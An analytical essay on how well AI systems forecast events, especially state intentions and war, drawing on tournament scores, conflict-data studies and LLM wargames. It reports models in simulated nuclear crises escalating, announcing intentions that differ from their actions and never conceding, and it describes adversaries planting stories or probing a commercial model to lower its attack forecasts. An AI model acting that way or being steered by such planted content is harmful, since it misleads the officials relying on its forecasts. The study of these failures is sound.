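Pooling bots' forecasts helps only up to a point. In spring 2026, teams of two to ten leading bots did better than the best bot alone, but larger teams did worse, and a team of all 173 was clearly worse. Some of the extra bots were bad forecasters. Bots also tend to run on the same few models and read the same news, so their errors probably cancel out less than those of independent people.

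In an informal test for *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to consult polls and betting markets before forecasting the 2026 US midterm elections. All ten predicted that the Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without the polls, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. The ten matching forecasts were closer to one forecast than to ten independent ones, because the chatbots relied on the same sources.

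### Between the expert and the formula

Meehl's formulas could use a qualitative fact only if someone had first coded it as a number. An AI forecaster reads text directly, so it can pick up a broken leg that no dataset records, such as the election Tigray held in September 2020 in defiance of Ethiopia's federal government. In the lens model, its C can be above zero, as an expert's can.

Averaging several runs can also make a bot more consistent, which raises Rs. If its answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of five has a standard deviation of about 4.5. An analyst can't do this alone, because remembering the first answer will influence the second. But averaging reduces only the scatter, so if all five runs misread the same article in the same way, the average is wrong too.

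An AI forecaster is harder to test than an expert or a formula in one respect. Williford and Atkinson could fit their model to the years before 1990 and test it on the 1990s, but a current language model's training text already includes histories of the 1990s. For a language model, Meehl's out-of-sample test therefore works only on questions whose answers become known after the training data ends.

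Robert de Neufville, the superforecaster who misjudged the invasion of Ukraine, used to think that AI's poor judgment would hold it back. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that he overrated judgment, which people often use when they have no time for analysis. An AI forecaster can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, and can look up base rates for almost every step. For one question, a system from the firm Preseen read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he also reports that the systems cannot open some web pages, are sometimes overconfident, and sometimes break the rules of probability.

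### The scores

In 2025, the best human forecasters were still clearly ahead of AI. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 and trailed the superforecasters. They also noted that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or two.

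Metaculus provides the best comparison because both sides answer the same questions. It picks ten professional forecasters for their records and gives them three days for each question, which they can discuss. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and cannot see what the professionals think. Metaculus chooses the ten bots on the team by their results on other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones.

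The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
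| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' latest score against the professionals as −0.26, equivalent to giving 59.8% to an outcome that the professionals gave 60%. A score of −20 would be equivalent to giving it 49%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 more than 90% of the time.

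The contests are too small to prove that bots and professionals forecast equally well. Where the professionals give 60%, the spring interval allows for bots that give anywhere from 57% to 61%. The best individual forecasters are also still human. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and the professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

In its tests on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute could not rule out that each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These comparisons depend on the 2024 round, in which 39 superforecasters each forecast once. The institute warns that its adjustment for question difficulty becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

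Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally work in teams and update. This is a good objection to the ForecastBench result, but the Metaculus professionals could talk to each other and the bots came just as close to them. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's reports that its professionals led "by a large margin", but that was in July 2026, before Metaculus had published its spring results.

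AI forecasters have done well in open competition too. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament open to anyone. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's own bots placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that fall, and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, when Preseen's system came third. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first AI victory. The winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants is usually lucky as well as good, so the win is weaker evidence than the team scores.

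### What the averages leave out about war

In spring 2026, bots and professionals both forecast 99 questions from a tournament covering 17 categories, including geopolitics, elections, sport and cryptocurrency. Metaculus breaks the scores down by question type but not by topic. The bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and 3.47 on numeric questions, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

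A near-tie overall could hide a large deficit on questions about war. If 10 of the 99 questions concerned armed conflict and the bots scored −20 on those, matching their overall score in mid-2025, those questions would lower their overall average by only two points, well within the margin of error. Ten questions would also be too few to measure the deficit precisely, because if scores varied as much as in the full set, the 95% interval would extend about 13 points either way.

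ForecastBench uses dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and data such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of conflict events, and market questions, which come from forecasting platforms. AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and in July Cassi's system became the first to rank above them on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment because many are about one-off events. Good Judgment points out that one of the institute's examples was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is very different from forecasting a novel crisis.

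Superforecasters had raised the same concern in a survey by the institute earlier that year. Many respondents thought AI excelled at weather, sport and finance but struggled with geopolitics, where data are sparse, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. These were opinions rather than scores, and AI forecasters have improved since.

The closest thing to a published contest on government decisions is a Financial Times comparison of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US central bank interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market and the superforecasters beat both. The AI's written reasoning also relied on market trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI briefly fell below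 90%. Their advantage on that decision was small, because a forecast of 88% scores 0.014 when the event happens, compared with 0 for a forecast of 100%. Central bankers also signal their decisions in advance, unlike generals planning an attack.

Bright Line Watch's political questions may provide better evidence, but its experts answered only six of them and it has not yet scored anyone's accuracy.

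### Language models on conflict data

Researchers have tested language models directly on armed conflict, but with older models. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* covered 22 countries, and the task was to predict whether deaths over 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. English-language coverage ranged from 0.29 news articles per violent event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Llama answered "yes" for every case in the least-reported conflict zones.

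The study first gave Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4o only the name of the country and the dates. In a second test, it added counts of violent events from three earlier months. It compared both models with a logistic regression that used 11 facts about the previous 30 days, such as total deaths and whether violence was rising, but not which country the forecast was for.

The score was F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are right: twice their product divided by their sum. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Here are the results for 660 test cases, 132 of which were escalations:

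| Forecast | Least-reported countries | Middle group | Most-reported countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama, country name only | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, country name only | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

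GPT-4o made the opposite mistake from Llama. It answered "no" to all 120 cases in Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and so missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Adding the event counts made both models worse overall. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* concludes that the models were sorting countries into violent and peaceful ones instead of forecasting change.

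This was not a fair contest by Meehl's standard, because the regression had better information. It used recent deaths, while the language models got event counts at most. The result does show that general knowledge of a country is a poor substitute for last month's figures. The regression was not impressive either, since in the least-reported countries it caught 64% of escalations and only 29% of its alarms were right. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o date from 2024 and had no search, so their scores are a poor guide to what the leading systems of late 2026 can do.

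In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave Llama much more information, including conflict statistics, economic indicators and the forecasts of two statistical models. The 310 cases came from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and 21% were escalations. Llama's F1 score was 0.278, while always predicting escalation would have scored about 0.35.

Asking Llama to reflect on its forecast raised the score only to about 0.30. The best version scored 0.379. In that version, Llama had to pick the reason for its uncertainty from a fixed list and then take the matching action, such as comparing conflicting sources one by one. A version that picked the reason at random scored 0.338, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Myanmar, the best version improved Llama's score from 0 to 0.353. In Ethiopia, where many armed groups were fighting, no version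 scored above 0.167.

Models also have trouble understanding what has already happened, which they need to do before they can forecast. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, asked small language models to sort reports of events in Nigeria and Cameroon into categories such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. Mistral's model was right 79% of the time on Nigeria and 70% on Cameroon, and the other three general-purpose models were also worse on Cameroon. Google's Gemma labelled about 18% of battles as attacks on civilians. An AI forecaster that made this mistake would base its forecasts on a false account of the war.

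Training two models on 81,104 African conflict events raised their accuracy to at least 94% in both countries, so the weakness on Cameroon can be fixed. The trained models were still more likely to treat violence as legitimate when the state was responsible.

Search will help less in places that few journalists cover, because it can only find what somebody has written. Reading local documents, as Preseen's system did in Ethiopia, could partly make up for this. No published test appears to compare the strongest AI forecasters that use search against a system like VIEWS.

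### What can inflate a score

The most serious danger is leakage, where the forecaster has access to the outcome. It arises in backtests, where researchers ask a model about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. Suppose a model would score 0.16 on questions whose answers it has no access to, but its training text contains the answers to a fifth of the test questions. If it gets those exactly right, its score falls to 0.128, an apparent improvement of 20%. Search can also leak outcomes, since a web page from before the event may have been edited afterwards. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid both problems by asking about events that haven't happened yet. The Financial Times's comparison was a backtest, though it included controls for information the model already had.

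Copying is harder to rule out. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price of each market question as it stood ten days before their forecast was due. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, works out what a forecaster would score by handing the price back unchanged. On the Brier Index, where higher is better, these were the scores on market questions in August 2026:

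| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| The price they saw, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The test models forecast much better when they could see the market price, but they would have done better still by copying it. About three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than a forecast that copied the price.

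Cassi and the superforecasters both scored better than the market. To compare forecasters who answered different questions, the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100. Dominus tested this difference for 527 sets of forecasts. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Without that correction, a lead as large as Cassi's would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000, and one as large as the superforecasters' about 17 times in 1,000. These uncorrected figures deserve some weight because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis.

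The comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters is fair because the superforecasters also saw the prices, but it measures only how much each improves on a public price. A ministry asking about an obscure border dispute usually has no such price. Without one, the test models scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%, though they lacked the research tools of a system like Cassi's.

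The choice of questions also matters. Writing good questions and determining the answers takes so much work that test designers automate it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that earlier automated sets relied on regularly updated data such as weather and stock prices, which limited their variety and usefulness, so they built a system to produce more varied questions. Even among ForecastBench's market questions, half had a price within five points of 0 or 100%, meaning traders already considered the outcome nearly certain.

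Two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved to "no", which helps bots that are prompted to favour the status quo. The same prompt could make a bot slow to forecast a surprise attack. Its average score would hardly show this, because each missed attack is one question among hundreds.

### Conditional and distant questions

Governments often want to know what would happen if they took a particular action, such as whether state A would attack B if an ally sent troops to B. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to in late 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

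Testing conditional forecasts takes many questions because most of the conditions never come true. A forecast of what will happen if an ally sends troops can't be scored if the ally never sends them. When conditions come true 10% of the time, a researcher needs 1,000 conditional questions to score 100.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a government what effect its decision would have. Allies send troops when an attack already looks likely, so attacks might be more common after deployments even if each deployment makes an attack less likely. To estimate the effect of the troops, a forecaster has to compare situations that are otherwise alike. An AI system could forecast every combination of the other facts that matter, which no panel of people would do. But nobody can check the results against history, because only one of the combinations happened. The institute is therefore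 experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Success in a game would be only weak evidence about real governments.

Long-range forecasts take years to score. Tetlock couldn't score forecasts he had collected in 1997 until 2022. AI companies replace their models several times in five years, so a model will be out of use before anyone can score its five-year forecasts. Researchers can't avoid the delay by testing models on past questions, because the models may have learned the outcomes in training. The questions that bots answered on Metaculus in spring 2026 were all due to resolve by May, so they didn't test long-range forecasting.

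Forecasts of AI progress suggest how longer-range forecasting can go wrong. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. AI probably matched that score five months later. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, and AI did. One miss at 5% proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters who usually do well by expecting continuity adjust too slowly when change speeds up.

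## Relying on AI forecasts of what a state intends

AI forecasters now do about as well as the best human forecasters on tournament questions, but few of those questions ask what a government will decide in a crisis. Tests of AI on any kind of foreign policy work are scarce. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened about 80,000 papers on AI and its governance and found 12 that evaluate AI systems on such work. They relied mostly on titles and abstracts, so they could have missed some, although a check of 500 rejected papers found none.

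A ministry that wants an AI forecast of a rival's intentions must judge how far the results of forecasting tournaments apply. Intentions are harder to forecast than most tournament subjects, but much of the difficulty affects human analysts too. It is a reason to distrust AI in particular only where it lowers AI's accuracy more than theirs.

### What makes intentions hard to forecast

The shortage of comparable past crises hurts a fitted formula more than it hurts an analyst or an AI forecaster, who can both read about the war of 1973. But it makes anyone's probabilities hard to check. Suppose a system forecasts a 15% chance of attack in each of 20 crises, and only one ends in an attack. The chance of seeing one attack or none would be 18% if the forecasts were right, and 74% if the true figure was 5%. Twenty crises would take years to collect, and they would still leave real doubt about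 whether the 15% should have been 5%.

Some builders of AI forecasting systems adjust the forecasts with a rule fitted to past questions, most of them about ordinary subjects. If the rule makes forecasts more extreme by squaring the odds, a 15% chance of attack becomes 3%. That may improve the average score on elections and prices while removing the warnings a defence ministry most needs.

The decisive facts are also often secret. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a research review by the Washington think tank fp21, concludes that access to classified information does not make forecasts more accurate, but that evidence comes from tournament questions that seldom depended on secret information. The public forecasters who foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine relied largely on intelligence that the US government had published, and an AI forecaster that reads only the news also depends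 on such disclosures. A government could give the AI intercepts, as it does its analysts, but the public accuracy scores would then no longer apply to the system in use. Pozniak and Sania point out that both the government and the vendor would have reasons to keep the system's failures quiet.

Governments lie about their plans, as Egypt did in 1973. AI may be easier to fool than an experienced analyst, because an opponent can plant stories and official statements for it to find. If a ministry's system runs on a commercial model, the opponent can also buy that model and test drafts on it until it forecasts a lower chance of attack, which isn't possible with a human analyst. Allies that rely on the same few vendors could all make the same mistake at once.

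A person or a machine can guard against deception by asking how likely the evidence would be if the other government were lying. If a state planning an attack would announce progress in talks as readily as one that wanted a deal, the announcement should not change the forecast. If the state planning an attack would be half as likely to announce progress, a 50% forecast of an attack should fall only to 33%.

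Sometimes a leader has not yet decided what to do, and then even someone who could read the leader's mind could offer only a probability near the middle. Sadat, for example, may have considered attacking in May 1973 and put it off. AI forecasters have an advantage here because they can repeat a forecast every hour as the leader's thinking changes. But the useful question is often conditional, such as whether the leader would attack if sanctions went ahead, and AI is still weak at conditional questions.

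A forecast can also change the decision it concerns. The economist and columnist Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, observes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, as the American warnings about Ukraine partly were. Cheap AI forecasts could speed up this effect by letting rivals watch each other continuously. Suppose two rivals, neither of which wants a war, each see a 10% chance that the other will attack, and each takes precautions that alarm the other. If every percentage point on one side's forecast adds half a point to the other's, both forecasts settle at 20%. If it adds nine tenths of a point, both climb to 100%.

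### Forecasts of the Iran war

The closest thing to a test of AI on a state's intentions is a study of the attack on Iran in February 2026. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave five language models the news published before each of 11 moments from 27 February to 6 March and asked 42 questions about what would happen next. The models' training data ended before the war began.

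On 27 February, the day before the attack, the news included reports from Omani mediators of "significant progress" in talks in Geneva. All five models identified that a strike might be close. But when asked whether Washington could put sanctions or diplomacy first, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave the talks a lot of weight and treated the military build-up as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated diplomacy much less likely, on the grounds that such a large deployment was politically hard to reverse. Yet when asked how the crisis would end, every model predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution, which is hard to reconcile with their other answers.

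Li, Li and Zhou scored each forecast as 1 minus the gap between the probability and the result, so always forecasting 50% earns 0.5 and perfect forecasts earn 1. The models averaged 0.79 on the war's economic effects, 0.74 on its outbreak, and 0.67 on both whether the war would spread to other countries and political signals from Iran's leaders. The researchers conclude that the models predicted economic consequences more reliably than they interpreted ambiguous intentions.

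That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It rests on nine economic questions and seven political ones, and some of the economic questions were easy, such as whether attacks on tankers could make oil prices volatile. The score also rewards overconfidence because it doesn't square the gap between forecast and outcome. The researchers wrote the questions after they knew which events had mattered, and one question for 27 February was about the announcement of "Operation Epic Fury", which suggested that an operation was coming.

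### Language models as national leaders

Kesten Green's students acted out conflicts and forecast the real decisions better than game theorists did. A language model can act out a crisis thousands of times for little money. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in a wargame. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models escalated, that some fell into arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use, and that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

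In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, forecast their opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

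Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of the games. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved conceding something to the opponent.

The games also tested how well the models could forecast intentions, but only those of other models. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 missed by 97 and Gemini by 149. Judging whether 85 is good would require the error of a no-change rule, which always predicts that the opponent will repeat its last move.

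An opponent's record was a poor guide to its behavior in games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 was passive in open-ended games and won none of them, but it won 75% of the games with a deadline, often by escalating sharply near the end. In two of those games, Gemini made much the same mistake as Aman had about Egypt, citing GPT-5.2's history of restraint just before a nuclear strike destroyed Gemini. In one of the two, Gemini had written that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but it still did not forecast one.

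Real leaders have behaved differently from the models. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Nikita Khrushchev made the kind of concession the models never made when he took Soviet missiles out of Cuba in 1962. Payne also describes a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne thinks simulations can be a powerful tool, but only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

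The set-up of an exercise greatly affects its results. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, putting each version of the question to them five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but used them in less than 2%. Payne's games averaged 16 turns. At 2% a turn, a model would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28% of games of that length, far below the 64% to 86% that his models reached.

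The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% some runs chose a nuclear option while others didn't. The models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when the state in question was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. That gap may reflect real differences in doctrine or a slant in the training text, and the design cannot separate the two. Jensen and colleagues had neither human answers nor correct answers to compare with the models' answers.

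The spread of a model's answers shows how much the model varies, not how uncertain the real decision is, so it would be a mistake to treat that 31% as a forecast about North Korea. If a model gave the same answer on every run, this method would give a probability of 0 or 100%, however little information the model had about the country. Converting runs into probabilities would require comparing them with what governments did in many real crises.

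The options listed in a simulation also affect what its actors do. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, replayed 121 proposals that one simulated organisation had made to another. The second organisation took the proposed action 5.8% of the time when nobody mentioned it, 35.5% after a full persuasive pitch, and 40.5% when the researchers merely listed it as available. A simulated leader given many military options may therefore be more likely to use force.

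Le and colleagues also checked their simulations against outside evidence, which is unusual. They cite a review of 35 simulation studies, 15 of which judged the simulations only by whether the behaviour looked plausible. Their models had to predict who would gain and who would lose from AI laws and policies. A single prompt covering all the parties did better than giving each party its own simulated agent, and letting the agents talk for many rounds brought no consistent gain. So role-playing the conflict, which helped Green's students, did not help these models. But the models were old, and the answers counted as correct came from published expert analyses, not from actual events.

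The same researchers tested predictions of whether 99 bills would become law. They scored each method by averaging the share of bills that became law and the share of bills that failed that it predicted correctly. A model that read the bill's text scored 0.80, while a base-rate rule that used only whether the bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86. The model beat the rule only when it also had a record of earlier events, which raised its score to 0.89.

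A related weakness appeared in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers ally with and betray each other. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes an AI player that used a language model to simulate its plans before moving. The plans did better in simulation than on the board, and comparing more candidate moves raised the predicted gains but hardly raised the real ones. The method helped mainly when the other players' moves were already known, but a foreign ministry wants a forecast to find out what other states will do.

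Some researchers now compare models with people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models and a group of MBA participants the same briefings and choices in four simulations. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compared models' behaviour in a simulated dispute over Greenland with that of real governments in territorial crises from 1945 to 2015. These are useful checks on whether models escalate about as often as people do, but a model that does could still be unable to predict what a particular leader will do next week.

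*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that a simulation without such validation is closer to a "Magic 8 Ball" than to a principled tool. A fair test would use crises picked without hindsight and give the simulated leader only what people knew on a certain date. It would then score the simulation's probabilities against a no-change forecast and against an AI forecaster that answers the question directly. Green's conflicts would no longer be suitable, because the models' training data probably includes how they ended.

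### Distrust and over-reliance

A good forecast is useful only if officials give it the right weight. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people chose to stake their pay on either an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

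Experts may be especially prone to ignoring good advice from an algorithm. fp21 describes an experiment in which forecasters with national-security experience were more likely to ignore such advice than those without it, and ended up less accurate.

People can also trust a machine too much, which researchers call automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected that whether people trust AI too little or too much would depend on how much they know about it. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security setting, with help from a human or an AI system. The people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The result is only suggestive for intelligence agencies, because the participants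 were members of the public with nothing at stake and an identification task has an answer that can be checked at once.

Trained people sometimes rely too heavily on automation even when lives are at stake. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes American air defence among its case studies of this error. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that over-reliance could also lead to unintended escalation.

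Forecasts of attack could easily lead officials to trust a system too much and then too little. Suppose a system correctly gives a 5% chance of attack in every crisis. There is a 36% chance that 20 crises in a row will end without an attack. If that happens, the system will seem never to be wrong, and officials may stop looking at the evidence themselves. When an attack does come, they may abandon the system, even though an attack should follow about one in 20 of its forecasts.

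### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *International Security* in 2022 that AI makes people more important in war. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper cars raise the demand for petrol. AI makes prediction cheaper, so it raises the value of the data that predictions need and the judgment needed to act on them. They use "judgment" to mean working out which outcomes matter and how much, whereas in Meehl's debate expert judgment meant making the forecast itself.

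Goldfarb and Lindsay argued that AI works well where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in routine logistics, and badly where data are poor and goals are in dispute, as in strategy. They also expected enemies to target each other's data and judgment. They thought that armies that adopted AI would become more complicated, because people would have to manage both.

The part about data holds up less well now than the rest. AI forecasters can work from news stories and documents that nobody prepared for them, so a lack of tidy datasets is less of a barrier than it looked in 2022. But adversaries can still plant stories for these systems to read, and that danger fits the paper's argument.

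AI can also produce recommendations easily, and the models in the nuclear benchmark recommended a course of action nearly every time. But a recommendation depends on somebody's judgment of what is worth risking, and a system that often changes its recommendation when asked again is a poor source of that judgment. Pozniak and Sania add that a government pursues security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own survival in office all at once, so defining success is partly political.

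The more serious worry is that judgment may become more valuable but be used less. Officials who can get a forecast in seconds may skip the debate that used to produce it. Harford compares this to having a language model write an essay, so that the person misses the thinking that drafting requires. Making a forecast can be worth more than the forecast itself, because experts and decision-makers have to consider together what might happen.

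### What governments have disclosed

Official sources describe the rules for forecasts better than the forecasts themselves. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires American analysts to express uncertainty in set phrases, each tied to a range of probabilities. According to the think tank fp21, 18 federal agencies, including the CIA and FEMA, reported in 2018 that they used "foresight" methods. These mostly involve planning for several imagined futures without estimating how likely each one is. The State Department set up a group for such work in 2022, after a review of the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The think tank found little evidence on whether these methods work, partly because practitioners have shown little interest in testing them.

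Much less has been written about AI. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into military planning and wargaming, with Scale AI as the main contractor. Scale AI researchers also helped build the nuclear benchmark. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements would still allow AI to write the assessments those humans read.

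No government appears to have published a record that scores AI forecasts of another state's intentions for accuracy. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a campaign group's investigation focused on Britain, concludes that intelligence agencies do their advanced data processing almost entirely in secret. Governments that plan with VIEWS get forecasts of deaths in conflict, not of what states will decide.

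### When a small probability should change a decision

How a ministry should act on a forecast depends on what its options cost. Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not an attack comes, and prevents a loss of L if one does. If the probability of attack is p, going without the precaution costs p × L on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. A farmer can use the same rule to decide whether a frost forecast justifies covering the crop.

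Here are three responses to a possible attack, with invented costs:

| Response | Cost | Loss it avoids if attacked | Act above | At 5% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly embassy families home | 1 | 50 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Call up reserves | 10 | 100 | 10% | No | Yes |
| Strike first | 140 | 200 | 70% | No | No |

The families should leave whether the forecast is 5% or 15%, since the flights are cheap. The reserves should stay at home at 5% and report for duty at 15%. Striking first is wrong at either probability because it makes war certain. At 15%, the expected loss is 30 from waiting (0.15 × 200) and 140 from striking, and there is an 85% chance that the other side was not going to attack. If a strike would cause as much loss as the attack it prevents, it is not justified at any probability.

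So the difference between 5% and 15% matters only to the call-up, and it is easy to lose. The rule that squares the odds would turn the 15% into 3%, and the reserves would not be called up. The official vocabulary might have the same effect. Under Directive 203, "very unlikely" covers everything from 5% to 20%, so a minister who reads that phrase cannot tell whether the forecast is above or below the 10% threshold.

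A government that follows the rule will usually look as if it panicked. If it calls up reserves in five separate crises, each with a 15% chance of attack, there is a 44% chance that no attack comes in any of them. Elazar lost standing after a single false alarm in May 1973. If ministers agreed on the threshold before a crisis, a false alarm would be less likely to look like a blunder.

The calculation so far assumes that the precaution does not affect what the other government does. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 300 without the reserves and 200 with them. At a 15% chance of attack, the expected loss is 45 from waiting (0.15 × 300) and 40 from calling up the reserves (10 for the call-up itself + 0.15 × 200), so the call-up is slightly better. If the call-up alarms the other side and raises the chance of attack to 20%, its expected loss rises to 50, which is worse than waiting. If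 it deters the other side and lowers the chance to 10%, its expected loss falls to 30. The most important forecast is therefore how the rival will react to the call-up, and tournament scores are a poor guide to how well AI can predict that.

A first strike requires far more reliable forecasts, because nobody can undo it. Even if an AI system's 80% forecasts of an attack were perfectly calibrated, one in five strikes based on them would start a war that the other side was not going to start. Nobody knows whether such forecasts are calibrated, because no AI forecaster has a record of many of them.
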